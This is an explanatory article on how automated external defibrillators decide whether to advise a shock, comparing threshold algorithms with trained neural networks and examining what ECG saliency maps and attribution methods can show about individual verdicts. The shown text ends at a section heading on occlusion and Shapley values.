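# Explaining an AI defibrillator's shock advice from the ECG

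## How a defibrillator decides whether to advise a shock

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable device for treating sudden cardiac arrest. It records the heart's electrical activity through two adhesive pads on the patient's chest. Because most people who use an AED cannot read this recording, the device's shock advice algorithm classifies it as shockable or non-shockable. If the recording is shockable, the device either delivers an electric shock or instructs the user to deliver one.

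Older algorithms measure a few properties of the ECG recording and compare them with limits that engineers chose. Some newer ones use a neural network, a program whose internal numbers are set by training on thousands of recordings that cardiologists have labelled. Nobody writes down the network's rule, so engineers and clinicians ask which part of the recording led to a given piece of advice, and whether they can trust that explanation.

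### The rhythms on the trace

The recording is an electrocardiogram (ECG), a plot of voltage against time. A standard hospital ECG shows the heart from twelve angles, but a defibrillator has only one channel, from its two pads.

Every beat of a healthy heart leaves the same marks on the trace. The P wave, a small rounded bump, appears first, as the upper chambers of the heart activate. The QRS complex, a sharp deflection that lasts about a tenth of a second, follows as the ventricles activate, the large lower chambers that pump blood to the lungs and the rest of the body. The tall upward peak of the QRS complex is the R wave. The T wave, a broader bump, appears as the ventricles recover, and then the trace runs almost flat until the next beat. Clinicians call this pattern normal sinus rhythm. Each R wave in this pattern marks one activation of the ventricles, so counting R waves gives the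 heart rate.

Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles. The impulse spreads slowly through ordinary muscle instead of along the heart's fast conducting fibres, so the complexes are broad, with smooth slopes. The beats are still separate and usually regular, although their shape keeps changing in polymorphic VT. Some patients in VT have a pulse and some do not, which makes the rhythm difficult for an automatic device to handle.

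In ventricular fibrillation (VF), uncoordinated electrical waves wander through the ventricles, so the muscle quivers without separate beats and the heart stops pumping blood. The trace is an irregular wavering line that seldom rests at its zero level. Each peak reflects a moment when many small currents happened to add up to a large voltage at the pads, rather than a beat. A doctor who asks which peak made the device advise a shock could reasonably expect someone to point to a broad complex in VT, but VF has no R waves to point to, and their absence may be the reason for the advice.

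Asystole is a nearly flat trace, and a shock cannot restart a heart in that state. The last pattern is an organised rhythm without a pulse, which clinicians call pulseless electrical activity. The trace shows recognisable QRS complexes and can look close to normal, but the heart is not pumping enough blood to produce a pulse. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity and does not directly show blood flow. This is one reason ZOLL (2025), in its AED 3 operator's manual, tells users to apply the device only to someone who is unconscious, is not breathing normally and has no pulse or other sign of circulation.

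Of these rhythms, only VF and VT may respond to a shock. Shocking any other rhythm brings no benefit and can make it worse. VF or VT is the first rhythm rescuers find in 10% to 30% of cardiac arrests outside hospital, according to Krasteva, Ménétré and colleagues (2020), in *Fully Convolutional Deep Neural Networks with Optimized Hyperparameters*, so the right first advice in most arrests is not to shock.

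### One analysis, from pads to shock

The user switches the device on, bares the patient's chest and sticks on the pads. The AED 3 then announces "DON'T TOUCH PATIENT, ANALYZING" and starts analyzing the ECG. Anyone giving chest compressions has to stop, because each compression adds swings to the voltage at the pads. However, Krasteva and colleagues cite evidence that a delay of 5 to 10 seconds between the last compression and the shock lowers the chance that the shock will work.

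Manufacturers therefore keep the stretch of trace short. A French AED studied in the field uses 5 seconds for its standard analysis (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system*, 2024). ZOLL's E Series defibrillator takes about 9 seconds, which its algorithm divides into three-second segments (ZOLL, *ECG Analysis Algorithm Accuracy*).

Philips (2017) has published an unusually full account of what its algorithm, SMART Analysis, does in this time. The device makes two checks as well as reading the rhythm. It measures the electrical resistance between the pads and, if this is too high, prompts the user to press them on more firmly. It also looks for artefact, meaning voltage that does not come from the heart, by comparing the trace with other signals from the pads. If the trace and these signals rise and fall together, something other than the heart is probably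 moving the trace.

The second check can fail. Philips published a recording in which the algorithm did not detect rapid compressions. The patient was in asystole, so the heart contributed almost nothing to the trace, but the device decided to shock based on peaks that all came from the compressions. When the compressions stopped, the trace went flat and the device disarmed itself without delivering a shock.

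Pacemaker pulses leave narrow spikes on the ECG trace, and the Philips algorithm tries to filter these out before it analyses the rhythm. The displayed and stored traces keep the spikes, so a doctor who reviews such a case sees a slightly different signal from the one the algorithm processed. That difference alone could make an explanation drawn over the stored trace misleading.

The device analyzes the rhythm in 4.5-second segments. It charges only after classifying at least one segment as shockable. If it classifies two segments as non-shockable first, it announces that no shock is advised. It keeps monitoring after charging and disarms if the rhythm changes.

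If the AED 3 advises a shock, the semi-automatic version sounds a tone and tells the user to press the flashing button. The fully automatic version counts down from three and delivers the shock itself. If the AED 3 doesn't advise a shock, it tells the user to start CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation) and begins a new analysis after a set period.

None of these prompts includes a reason. The script in Philips (2021) goes from "Analyzing heart rhythm" to "Shock advised" and then to the flashing orange button. On the company's OnSite model, Philips (2023) describes a caution light that flashes during analysis and stays on when the device advises a shock, but the light is meant to keep people from touching the patient. The *Fully Automatic AED Plus Administrator's Guide*, for a ZOLL device, comes closest to a reason with voice prompts that indicate whether the rhythm is shockable or non-shockable,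 but these only restate the advice. ZOLL also notes that the AED Plus screen may show the ECG waveform, along with the shock count and elapsed time. A paramedic could interpret that waveform, but nothing on it marks what the algorithm used.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the goals of 1997

Two numbers summarise how well a shock advice algorithm performs. Sensitivity is the share of shockable traces for which it advises a shock. Specificity is the share of non-shockable traces for which it advises none. As formulas:

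- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

TP is the number of shockable traces for which the algorithm advises a shock, and FN is the number of shockable traces it misses. TN is the number of non-shockable traces for which it correctly advises no shock, and FP is the number for which it wrongly advises one. If a test set has 200 traces of VF and the algorithm advises a shock on 190, its sensitivity for VF is 95%. A device that always advised a shock would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, so the two measures should be considered together.

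In 1997 the American Heart Association (AHA) published goals for both numbers, and manufacturers still report their results against them. The goals differ by type of rhythm, and amplitude and rate separate some of the types. Amplitude is measured in microvolts (µV), or millionths of a volt, and a healthy person's R wave often reaches about 1,000 µV.

| Rhythm | Usual limits | Right advice | AHA goal |
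|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse VF | amplitude above 200 µV | shock | sensitivity over 90% |
| Rapid VT | rate above 150 beats per minute | shock | sensitivity over 75% |
| Normal sinus rhythm | visible P, QRS and T waves | no shock | specificity over 99% |
| Other organised rhythms | none | no shock | specificity over 95% |
| Asystole | amplitude below 100 µV for more than 4 seconds | no shock | specificity over 95% |
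| Fine VF | amplitude of 100 to 200 µV | intermediate | none |
| Slow VT | rate below the limit for rapid VT | intermediate | none |

The borders are partly a matter of convention. *Sequential algorithm for life threatening cardiac pathologies detection* puts the line between slow and rapid VT at 180 beats per minute and gives 150 to 180 as the possible range. A trace at 165 can therefore count as shockable in one study and intermediate in another.

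The AHA set no goal for the two intermediate rhythms because it is uncertain whether a shock would help. Manufacturers report what their devices do with these traces, but no result counts as a failure. Researchers often leave them out. Krasteva and colleagues did so, and also excluded traces that changed rhythm partway or had heavy artefact. Their best network reached a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 99.4% on the remaining traces, which are easier to classify.

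People decide the correct answers in these tests. Philips had three cardiologists review each of the more than 3,000 segments in its collection and took the majority view as correct. By far the most disagreements were about whether an AED should shock a particular kind of VT. An algorithm can therefore be marked wrong on a trace because two cardiologists outvoted a third.

Enrolment rules can also affect results from real arrests. Didon and colleagues examined 285 patients treated by the Paris Fire Brigade. In the standard analysis, with compressions stopped, the AED advised a shock in all 283 cases of VF. It wrongly advised a shock for 5 of 155 organised rhythms other than normal sinus rhythm, and for 2 of 84 cases of asystole. Those error rates are within the AHA's goals. But the study enrolled only patients for whom the device had found a shockable rhythm at its first analysis. This excluded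 any patient whose VF the device missed at that point, so the perfect sensitivity is partly a result of the enrolment rule.

### Thresholds and trained networks

*A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Le, 2022) sorts the algorithms into three families: those that compare measurements with thresholds, those that feed measurements into a trained classifier, and deep networks that can use the ECG trace directly.

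SMART Analysis belongs with the first. For each segment, it computes a rate, a score for conduction (how narrow and sharp the QRS complexes are) and a score for stability (how consistently the waveform repeats its shape). A segment with a median amplitude below 0.1 mV counts as asystole regardless of these three values. Otherwise, the algorithm treats the values as a point in three-dimensional space and advises a shock only if that point lies above a dividing surface.

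The surface is tilted, so the minimum rate at which the device will advise a shock depends on the other two scores. The minimum is about 135 per minute for the most chaotic rhythms. VF has no beats, so its "rate" can only be a count of waves. For a regular tachycardia with very slow conduction, the minimum is about 165, and it rises as the complexes become sharper. Philips gives the example of an infant with a sinus rhythm of 250 beats per minute. The device advises no shock because conduction and stability are excellent, which puts the point below the surface.

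That last sentence explains a single verdict. The device never announces this explanation, but an engineer can read it from the algorithm, in terms a cardiologist would recognise. Mistakes can be explained the same way. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man in cardiac arrest whose ventricles had stopped producing beats while the upper chambers went on fibrillating. The small waves from the upper chambers measured between 0.08 and 0.2 millivolts. His AED treated only signals under 0.08 millivolts as asystole, so it classified the waves as fine VF and delivered a shock. The error came from this limit, which someone can look up and change. Other AEDs set it between 0.1 and 0.2 millivolts, and one with a limit of 0.2 would have classified the same stretch as asystole.

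A convolutional network, the usual kind of deep network for this task, instead takes the list of voltages as its input, which is 625 numbers for 5 seconds at 125 samples a second. The network slides a filter, which is a short row of weights, along this list. At each position it multiplies the weights by the voltages beneath them and adds up the results. For example, the filter (−1, 2, −1) gives 10 over a sharp spike with the values 0, 5, 0. Over a steady slope with the values 1, 2, 3, it gives 0. This filter therefore responds to sudden peaks but not to steady slopes.

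A real network has many filters, usually longer than this one, and it sets negative results to zero. It then thins out the results, typically by keeping only the larger of each neighbouring pair, and slides a second set of filters over what is left. Each value in the second layer depends on a longer stretch of the original trace, so it can respond to a combination, such as a sharp deflection followed by a quiet interval. After several layers, the network combines the results into one number between 0 and 1, and a cut-off determines whether the device advises a shock.

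The weights start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them automatically. It repeatedly compares the network's output with the cardiologists' label for each trace and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The finished network may contain a filter that responds to QRS complexes, but the procedure doesn't require one, and no part of the network carries a label such as "rate" or "conduction". An engineer can print every weight and repeat the whole calculation for a given patient, but this complete account of the verdict would be almost useless to a cardiologist.

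Philips also used labelled traces to design its algorithm, so the contrast is smaller than it first seems. People chose and named the quantities that the Philips algorithm combines, whereas training produced those in the other algorithm. Nguyen and colleagues' second family falls between the two. Yoon, Hong and Lee (2025), in *Multi-layer perceptron neural network-based algorithm for automatic external defibrillator*, feed heart rate, QRS measurements and several other named quantities into a neural network. A doctor can understand each input, but not how the network weighs them.

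Krasteva and colleagues argue for giving up named quantities because an AED has little memory and little time, so its measurements of the waves are often crude, and a good classifier cannot repair bad measurements. Nguyen and colleagues add that the threshold methods in their review all had a sensitivity well below the AHA's 90% goal. That finding is limited evidence about marketed devices, because the methods were academic, were tested on public databases, and mostly used one or two measurements. Philips reports a sensitivity of 99% for VF from its own tests, using three measurements and a gate. Its sensitivity for rapid VT is 78%, only just above the goal for that rhythm, so a network has more room to improve there.

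### Which devices use a trained network

As of 2026, public documents identify one AED that gives its shock advice with a trained neural network, the Avive AED from the Californian company Avive Solutions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 31 October 2022. The FDA's summary of the evidence, which Innolitics' *Avive Automated External Defibrillator (AED) System* reproduces, states that the rhythm detector "is a neural network algorithm". The company drew its training, validation and test traces from a database of more than 23,000 recordings, with no overlap between the three sets. The summary does not specify the type of network, but Avive (2020) had announced a study of a convolutional network for its coming AED, and Avive cites that study in the device's specifications. The device is fully automatic, so it delivers the shock without any action by the user.

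A second device, the Jewel, comes close. It is a defibrillator that at-risk patients wear as a chest patch for days at a time, and the FDA approved it on 30 April 2025. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) attributes its detection of VT and VF to a "machine learning-based model" but does not specify whether that model is a neural network. Unlike an AED patient, the wearer may be awake and can delay the shock during an alarm.

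There is too little public information about most other devices to tell whether they use trained networks. The FDA's summary for the Philips FR3, in Innolitics' *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator*, mentions only a "proprietary shock advisory algorithm". Two of the four researchers in the study by Krasteva and colleagues work for Schiller, an AED manufacturer, but the study presents its network as a candidate for future devices. Other companies may already use trained networks without having said so.

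In testing, Avive's network advised a shock for 98.9% of coarse VF and 99.0% of rapid VT, and wrongly advised one for 2 of 288 organised rhythms other than normal sinus rhythm. It made no errors on normal sinus rhythm or asystole. Avive and Philips both meet the AHA's goals.

The two devices differ on the intermediate rhythms. Avive's network advised a shock for 92.5% of 80 traces of fine VF and 86.4% of 66 traces of other VT. The Philips figures work out at 52% of 100 traces of fine VF and 13% of 115 traces of other VT. The companies used different traces and may have defined these classes differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is still very large for two devices that meet the same standard. Philips says it made its algorithm cautious about VT because such patients may have a pulse, and about very fine VF because what looks like VF may be artefact from handling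 the patient. The FDA's summary gives no corresponding reason for the Avive network. Its higher shock rates could come from the way cardiologists labelled the training traces, from a cut-off that the company chose, or from some feature of the waveform that the network learned to use.

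## What it means for a peak to drive the verdict

A doctor reviewing a shock may ask whether the tallest peak on the stored trace drove the device's advice. "Drove" can mean at least three things, and the same peak can drive the advice in one sense but not in another.

### Dependence, contribution and sufficiency

The verdict depends on a peak if the device would have given the opposite advice without it. A peak contributes to the verdict if it accounts for part of the score that the device compares with its cut-off. A peak is sufficient if it would have led to the same advice without the other peaks.

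A peak can contribute to the verdict without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose a device adds one point for each tall peak and advises a shock at five points. If a trace has exactly five tall peaks, each is necessary and contributes a fifth of the score, but none is sufficient. With a sixth peak, no single peak is necessary, although each still contributes a sixth. If the manufacturer then lowers the cut-off to one point, every peak is sufficient. The peaks look the same in all three cases, so a cardiologist can't tell from the trace alone in which of these ways a peak drives the verdict.

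One way to test whether the shock advice depends on a peak is to delete the peak and run the algorithm again, but the result can also depend on what replaces it. A flat line leaves a short quiet gap, which is typical between complexes in an organised rhythm, so the advice might change because of the gap rather than because the peak is missing.

A single peak's contribution is hard to define when the verdict depends on several peaks together. For example, two R waves 0.3 seconds apart indicate a rate of 200 beats per minute, which can't be measured from either wave alone. Someone has to choose how to divide the credit between them, and the common methods (gradients, Grad-CAM and Shapley values) divide it differently.

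### Four test strips

A five-second strip of coarse VF might have a dozen tall peaks of similar height. If any one of them were missing, a cardiologist would still call the strip VF and an accurate algorithm would still advise a shock. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on any single peak. But the peaks do matter as a group, because the trace might be flat enough to count as asystole if all twelve were missing.

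Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a typical example, two people throw stones at a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The window would have broken if either person hadn't thrown, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither throw broke it. Such cases are a problem for the theories covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, which explain "c caused e" through the conditional "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred". The best known of these is David Lewis's, published in 1973. According to Hitchcock (2007), many philosophers, though not Lewis, think overdetermination shows that an event can be a cause even when the effect would have occurred without it. Hitchcock found none of the many attempts to deal with these cases entirely satisfactory.

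Andreas and Guenther (2022) instead start from the cause. They set aside whether the effect happened and ask whether it follows once the cause is in place. If we assume only four of the twelve VF peaks, the five-point rule doesn't settle whether a shock follows. Adding another peak brings the score to five and a shock follows, so that peak counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to every other peak. There are 792 ways to choose five peaks out of twelve, and each peak belongs to 330 of these groups, so all twelve are equally causes. This is a reasonable answer in philosophy, but it doesn't much help a doctor who wants to know which peak led to the shock.

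None of the twelve peaks is sufficient on its own either, because a lone peak on an otherwise quiet trace looks more like a heartbeat than like fibrillation.

The device advises no shock for a nearly flat strip, which has no peak to remove. No short stretch is sufficient for that verdict, because the AHA's definition of asystole requires a low amplitude for more than four seconds, and one flat second could be the pause between two slow beats. The verdict depends on the amplitude of the whole strip. Shrinking a 300 µV VF strip to a quarter of its height leaves every peak in place and in proportion, but at 75 µV the strip falls below the limit for asystole. The device advises no shock because the strip has no tall peaks anywhere, and no mark on one part of the trace could show that.

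A single peak is most likely to drive the verdict on a strip of low, irregular waves with one clear QRS complex among them. The complex shows that the ventricles activated together, which fibrillating ventricles cannot do. A cardiologist would therefore suspect that the waves come from the atria or from movement. The man whose AED mistook atrial waves for fine VF had no ventricular beats at that point, and one beat during the analysis might have changed the advice.

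If a network responds to the complex in this way, its verdict depends on one peak in one place. It is harder to test on this strip whether the peak is sufficient for the verdict. Flattening the rest of the trace doesn't test this, because a flat trace leads to "no shock" with or without a QRS complex. The test is informative only if the other waves would have led to a shock without the peak.

Peaks that do not come from the heart can also drive a verdict. In the Philips recording of compressions during asystole, the decision to shock depended on the compression peaks as a group. Removing one would probably have changed nothing, so this is another case of overdetermination. Pacemaker spikes could cause the opposite error. A pacemaker can keep firing while the ventricles fibrillate, and an algorithm that mistook its spikes for QRS complexes could withhold a shock the patient needs. An explanation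 that attributed the decision to the spikes would describe the algorithm correctly, and would be useful mainly for exposing its mistake.

### Is "no shock" easier to locate than "shock"?

The VF strip and the strip with one QRS complex suggest that a shock verdict for VF depends on disorder spread across the trace, while a "no shock" verdict can depend on a single complex. An engineer might therefore be able to trace a "no shock" verdict to one part of the strip more often than a shock verdict. This inference rests only on how the rhythms look. To test it, someone would have to measure, over many strips, how much of the trace must be altered to reverse each verdict.

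Bender and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, studied a network that diagnoses hospital ECGs. They used attribution methods, which give each part of the input a share of the output. Visible P waves received clearly negative scores for atrial fibrillation, a rhythm in which the upper chambers quiver and produce no P waves. A normal wave in a definite place counted against a disorganised rhythm, and a QRS complex might count against VF in the same way.

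This argument has limits. A normal five-second strip contains about five QRS complexes, so "no shock" usually doesn't depend on any single one either. An engineer could name the kind of feature that mattered but not the specific beat. Asystole, where no particular part of the strip accounts for the advice, is also very common. It made up 65% of the non-shockable strips from real cardiac arrests in the validation set of Krasteva and colleagues (2,252 of 3,469). And a broad VT complex is a definite feature that supports "shock", although it takes at least two to show a fast rate.

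That leaves slow organised rhythms, where a strip may contain only one or two complexes, and even these may not determine the advice. In *Shock Advisory Neural Network for Continuous Detection of Ventricular Fibrillation, Organized Rhythm and Asystole*, Jekova, Ménétré and colleagues (2024) tested a system that also separates the two non-shockable classes, organised rhythm and asystole. Agonic rhythms are slow, with complexes that are wider than they are high. On traces free of compressions, the system classified 67 of 218 agonic rhythms as asystole. The advice not to shock was still correct, but it probably depended more on the long flat stretches than on the complexes.

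### A network from 2020, layer by layer

Whether anyone can attribute a verdict to a particular part of the ECG also depends on how the network combines the different parts. As a historical example, Krasteva and colleagues published the full layout of their best network in 2020. It has only 7,521 trained parameters, so it is small enough to follow by hand.

The input is the list of 625 voltages from a five-second trace. The researchers kept the real amplitudes because these help to identify asystole. The list then goes through five blocks, each of which filters it and then thins it. The filters are 10 samples wide and must fit entirely inside the list, so filtering shortens it by 9 values. The thinning step, called max-pooling, halves the length and drops any leftover value at the end.

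| Block | Filters | Length after filtering | Length after pooling | Samples of trace behind each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 616 | 308 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 299 | 149 | 31 |
| 3 | 15 | 140 | 70 | 71 |
| 4 | 10 | 61 | 30 | 151 |
| 5 | 5 | 21 | 10 | 311 |

The last column follows from the other steps. A filter covers 10 samples, and pooling two neighbouring results makes 11. The pooled values are now 2 samples apart, so the next filter reaches 9 × 2 = 18 samples further and pooling adds another 2, which gives 31. The spacing doubles with every block, so the later blocks add 40, 80 and 160 samples. The total, called the receptive field, is 311 samples, or about 2.5 seconds. VF has very roughly five waves per second, so the receptive field holds about a dozen waves.

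After the fifth block, each of the five filters has ten values, one for each of ten overlapping stretches that start about a quarter of a second apart. The network keeps only the largest of the ten. It then combines the five remaining numbers, g₁ to g₅, into one output p:

- x = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + w₄g₄ + w₅g₅ + b
- p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The network learns the weights w₁ to w₅ and the constant b during training. An output near 0 means shockable and an output near 1 means non-shockable. The five numbers are never negative, because the network sets negative filter results to zero. A number with a positive weight can therefore only raise the output, towards "no shock", and one with a negative weight can only lower it, towards "shock".

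The verdict is computed from these five numbers alone, and an engineer can look up exactly which of the ten stretches supplied each one. But each stretch lasts 2.5 seconds, which is half of the strip. The five numbers may also come from five different stretches, and nothing in the structure guarantees that any of them comes from a single peak.

The 2.5 seconds is an upper limit. A sample at the edge of the stretch can affect the final value by only one route through the positions in the five blocks, whereas the sample at the centre has 20,000. Training may also leave some weights close to zero. A filter might therefore respond to something as short as a QRS complex, but confirming this would require testing the trained network.

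A peak's chance of affecting the advice also depends on its position in the strip. A peak in the first quarter of a second falls in only one of the ten stretches, while a peak near the middle falls in all ten.

### What the maximum does to a single peak

Because the network keeps only the largest value, deleting the peak behind it may barely change the result. In an invented example, suppose one of the five numbers responds to VF waves and has a weight of −2. On a VF strip, its ten values lie between 3.0 and 3.4, and x is −6. If someone deletes the peak behind the 3.4, another stretch supplies 3.3 instead. The sum x rises to −5.8 and p rises from 0.0025 to 0.0030, so the device still advises a shock.

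Suppose another of the five responds to QRS complexes and has a weight of +2. A single complex raises it from 0.5 to 6, which adds 11 to the original sum. The output rises from 0.0025 to 0.993, and the advice changes to "no shock". With the same structure, one QRS complex can therefore change the advice even if one VF peak does not. One burst of VF-like waves could also override an otherwise normal strip, so taking the maximum does not by itself make "no shock" easier to locate in the ECG.

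The VF case is closer to one stone breaking the window while a second flies just behind it than to two stones hitting the window together. Philosophers call this preemption, because the actual cause cuts off a backup. Most people are sure that the stone in front broke the window, even though the window would have broken anyway. Doubts about how his theory treated preemption led Lewis to propose what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "a fairly radical revision". Likewise, the stretch with the 3.4 did supply the number in the network, but its lead was tiny, and slightly different noise could have put another stretch ahead.

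High accuracy doesn't show whether a network relies on single waves or on the rhythm over several seconds. Krasteva and colleagues trained 4,216 networks with randomly chosen settings, then built an optimised version for each number of blocks. They compared these versions by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. By the same arithmetic, each final number in the one-block version can depend on only 51 samples, or 0.4 seconds. That is enough for about two VF waves, yet this network reached 96.7%. The two-block version reached 99.0% with stretches of 0.9 seconds, and the four-block version reached 99.3% with stretches of 4.1 seconds. The chosen five-block network reached 99.5%.

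### What the test results cover

The five-block network was tested on 739 shockable and 5,921 non-shockable strips. It missed 3 of the shockable strips (99.6% sensitivity) and wrongly advised a shock on roughly 35 of the others (99.4% specificity). All 3 misses were on strips from real cardiac arrests, where the sensitivity was 98.7% and the specificity 99.2%. The other strips came from portable heart monitors and seem to have been easier. Only 8 of the cardiac arrest strips showed VT, so there is very little evidence of how the network handles that rhythm.

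The researchers also used these strips to choose the network's settings, which tends to inflate the measured performance. A later paper from the same group, *Implementing Deep Neural Networks on ARM-Based Microcontrollers* (2025), avoids this problem by testing a ten-second version of the network on 7,482 separate strips from cardiac arrests. That version's sensitivity for VF was 98.6% and its specificity was 99.5%.

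They then rounded the network's internal numbers so that it would run quickly on a small, low-power chip. The milder of two forms of rounding reversed 7 verdicts and the stronger reversed 11, often on strips with difficult features such as tall T waves, a rapid heart rate or noisy asystole. The traces were unchanged, and the milder rounding moved the output on the 7 strips by only 0.03 to 0.05. When a verdict is this close to the cut-off, deleting any of several minor peaks might reverse it too. Dependence then picks out too many peaks, although it picks out none on clear VF.

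Krasteva and colleagues excluded intermediate rhythms, strips with heavy artefact and strips with pacemaker impulses. A doctor would most want an explanation in these cases, because the right advice is uncertain or a peak may not come from the heart. The published accuracy therefore does not cover the test strip with a pacemaker spike or compression artefact. Didon and colleagues also excluded patients with pacemakers from their study of a working AED, so field data don't cover all of these cases either.

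Some evidence from children in cardiac arrest suggests that such traces can be much harder. In *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of rhythm analysis in these patients, the algorithm advised a shock for 71 of 73 strips of VF but only 3 of 6 strips of fine VF. It also missed 4 of 6 strips of rapid VT, which does count as shockable. The samples are tiny, but an overall accuracy figure would hide these errors almost completely.

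### What later networks changed

In *Optimization of End-to-End Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jekova and Krasteva (2021) trained a network on traces recorded during chest compressions, with their artefacts, so that rescuers would not have to stop as often. The network uses 10 seconds of trace and has three blocks and 50 final maxima instead of 5. Each maximum can depend on at most 131 samples, or about 1 second of the trace, which narrows the location considerably.

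Of the 50 maxima, 28 have positive weights, which favour "shock" in this network, and 22 have negative weights, which favour "no shock". Some filters' responses therefore count as positive evidence for VF, so a shock verdict does not rest only on missing QRS complexes. This weakens the idea that only a "no shock" verdict can be traced to a location in the ECG.

Researchers used the maxima to investigate individual mistakes. On one VF strip, chest compressions had left sharp, regular deflections that resembled QRS complexes. Several "no shock" maxima were high, and the network gave a probability of only 0.007 that the rhythm was shockable. On another strip, the patient had an organised rhythm, but compressions had produced a slow wave with no visible QRS complexes. Many "shock" maxima were high, and the network gave a probability of 0.858. Overall, the network detected 89% of VF and correctly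 advised no shock for about 91% of the other strips. This performance is well below what networks achieve on clean traces.

These are among the most concrete accounts of individual shock verdicts from a trained network. However, the researchers inferred the artefact's role from the filter responses. Testing whether the verdict depended on the artefact would require removing it and running the network again, which they did not report doing.

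A recording in Krasteva, Didon and colleagues (2023), *Deep Learning Strategy for Sliding ECG Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, comes closer to such a test. Every second, their network analysed the most recent 10 seconds of trace. The patient was in VF, but the compression artefact again looked like QRS complexes, and the shock probability stayed below 0.05 for nine analyses in a row. Then the rescuers paused compressions to give breaths. As clean trace replaced the artefact, the probability rose and the advice changed to "shock". The patient was still in VF, so the artefact had very probably kept the advice at "no shock". Many deflections disappeared together, so the effect can't be traced to any one of them.

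The 2023 network also averages over time instead of taking the maximum. For a ten-second strip, each final number is the average of 140 positions, and a narrow peak can affect only about 17 of them. A single QRS complex is therefore less likely to decide the verdict, because its effect is averaged with the rest of the strip. However, averaging makes each position's contribution to the final sum easier to define, as its value multiplied by the weight and divided by 140. Each position still covers about 1 second of trace, so dividing its contribution among the peaks inside it requires another method.

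Neither network provides much information about VT. The 2023 database contained only 18 cases of rapid VT among 13,570 episodes, too few for the researchers to report results. This is unfortunate because VT is the shockable rhythm in which a doctor could most plausibly point to a particular complex.

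## What a saliency map computes on a shockable trace

A saliency map, or heat map, colours each part of an ECG trace by its attribution, meaning its share of the network's output. Different methods of computing attributions can highlight different peaks for the same shock advice, even when nobody has made a mistake.

In the formulas below, v₁ to v₆₂₅ are the voltages in a five-second strip, v is the whole list, and s(v) is the network's score for it. A positive score favours "shock". The network converts the score into p, the probability of "shockable", with the same formula as the five-block network of Krasteva and colleagues. In that network a positive score favours "no shock", but the methods work in the same way.

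### Input gradients

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, ∂s/∂vᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when voltage i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If it equals 2, raising that voltage by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. In *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps*, Jones, Deligianni and Dalton (2022) describe how to compute it for ECGs by running the trace forward through the network, then working back from the output to a derivative at every input point. One backward pass gives all 625 values.

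A tall peak doesn't necessarily have a large gradient. For the filter (−1, 2, −1) over the spike 0, 5, 0, the gradient is the filter's weights, and it would be the same over a spike ten times as tall. Some maps therefore multiply each sample's gradient by its voltage. For this spike the result is 0, 10, 0, which adds up to the filter's output. But a sample at zero volts always gets zero, even if the network responds to a quiet stretch.

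The map also depends on whether the programmer differentiates the score s or the probability p. By the chain rule, ∂p/∂vᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂s/∂vᵢ. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at 0.999. This factor is the same for every sample in a strip, so the choice doesn't change the pattern of colours within the strip. But if strips share a colour scale, the probability map for a very confident output would look almost blank next to the map for a doubtful one.

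Jones and colleagues wanted to find biases that don't show up on a single ECG. Their networks classified individual heartbeats, so they cut each map into 0.1-second pieces, counting outwards from the R wave, and worked out a typical map for each type of beat. VF has no R waves, so its maps can't be combined this way.

### Grad-CAM and its 21 positions

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the values inside a convolutional layer, usually the last one, instead of the voltages. Let Aₖₜ be the response of filter k at position t, and let T be the number of positions. The method computes:

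- αₖ = (1/T) × Σₜ ∂s/∂Aₖₜ
- Mₜ = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖₜ)

The weight αₖ is the average gradient over all positions of filter k, and Mₜ is the map's value at position t. *Interpretable temporal fusion network of multi- and multi-class arrhythmia classification* (2025) follows the same main steps: averaging the gradients for each filter, multiplying each filter's responses by that average, and adding up the filters. The usual formula also sets negative sums to zero, which removes any position that counted against the verdict. A Grad-CAM map for "shock" therefore can't show a QRS complex that favoured "no shock", which would take a second map computed for "no shock".

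The map has one value for each position in the layer. In the five-block network, the last convolution has 21 positions, so the plotting software stretches 21 values over 625 samples. Each value then covers about 30 samples, or 0.24 seconds. That is longer than a QRS complex, so the map can't separate the complex from its surroundings.

Stretching can also put the colours in the wrong place. By the same arithmetic that gave the receptive field, each of the 21 values depends on up to 295 samples, and neighbouring values start 16 samples apart, so the first value is centred on sample 148 and the last on sample 468. Software that spreads the values evenly across the whole strip draws the first more than a second too early and the last more than a second too late. Only the colours near the middle are roughly in the right place.

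*Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection from ECG Using Time-Frequency Fusion* (2026) notes that stretching its Grad-CAM maps smooths them mildly and causes minor shifts. Shifts should be small in a network that pads the ends of the strip before filtering, but the five-block network doesn't pad them.

The last pooling step drops position 21, so the final 26 samples of the strip, about 0.2 seconds, can't affect the shock advice. Grad-CAM may colour them anyway, because it multiplies a filter's response at position 21 by the filter's gradient averaged over all positions, even though the gradient at position 21 is zero.

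An earlier layer gives a finer map. The first convolution has 616 positions, each computed from 10 samples, but its filters respond only to short shapes that the network has not yet combined into a rhythm. Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, saw this trade-off in networks that measure ECG intervals. Maps from an early layer marked several features of the heartbeat, while maps from later layers narrowed to the relevant wave.

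### Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values

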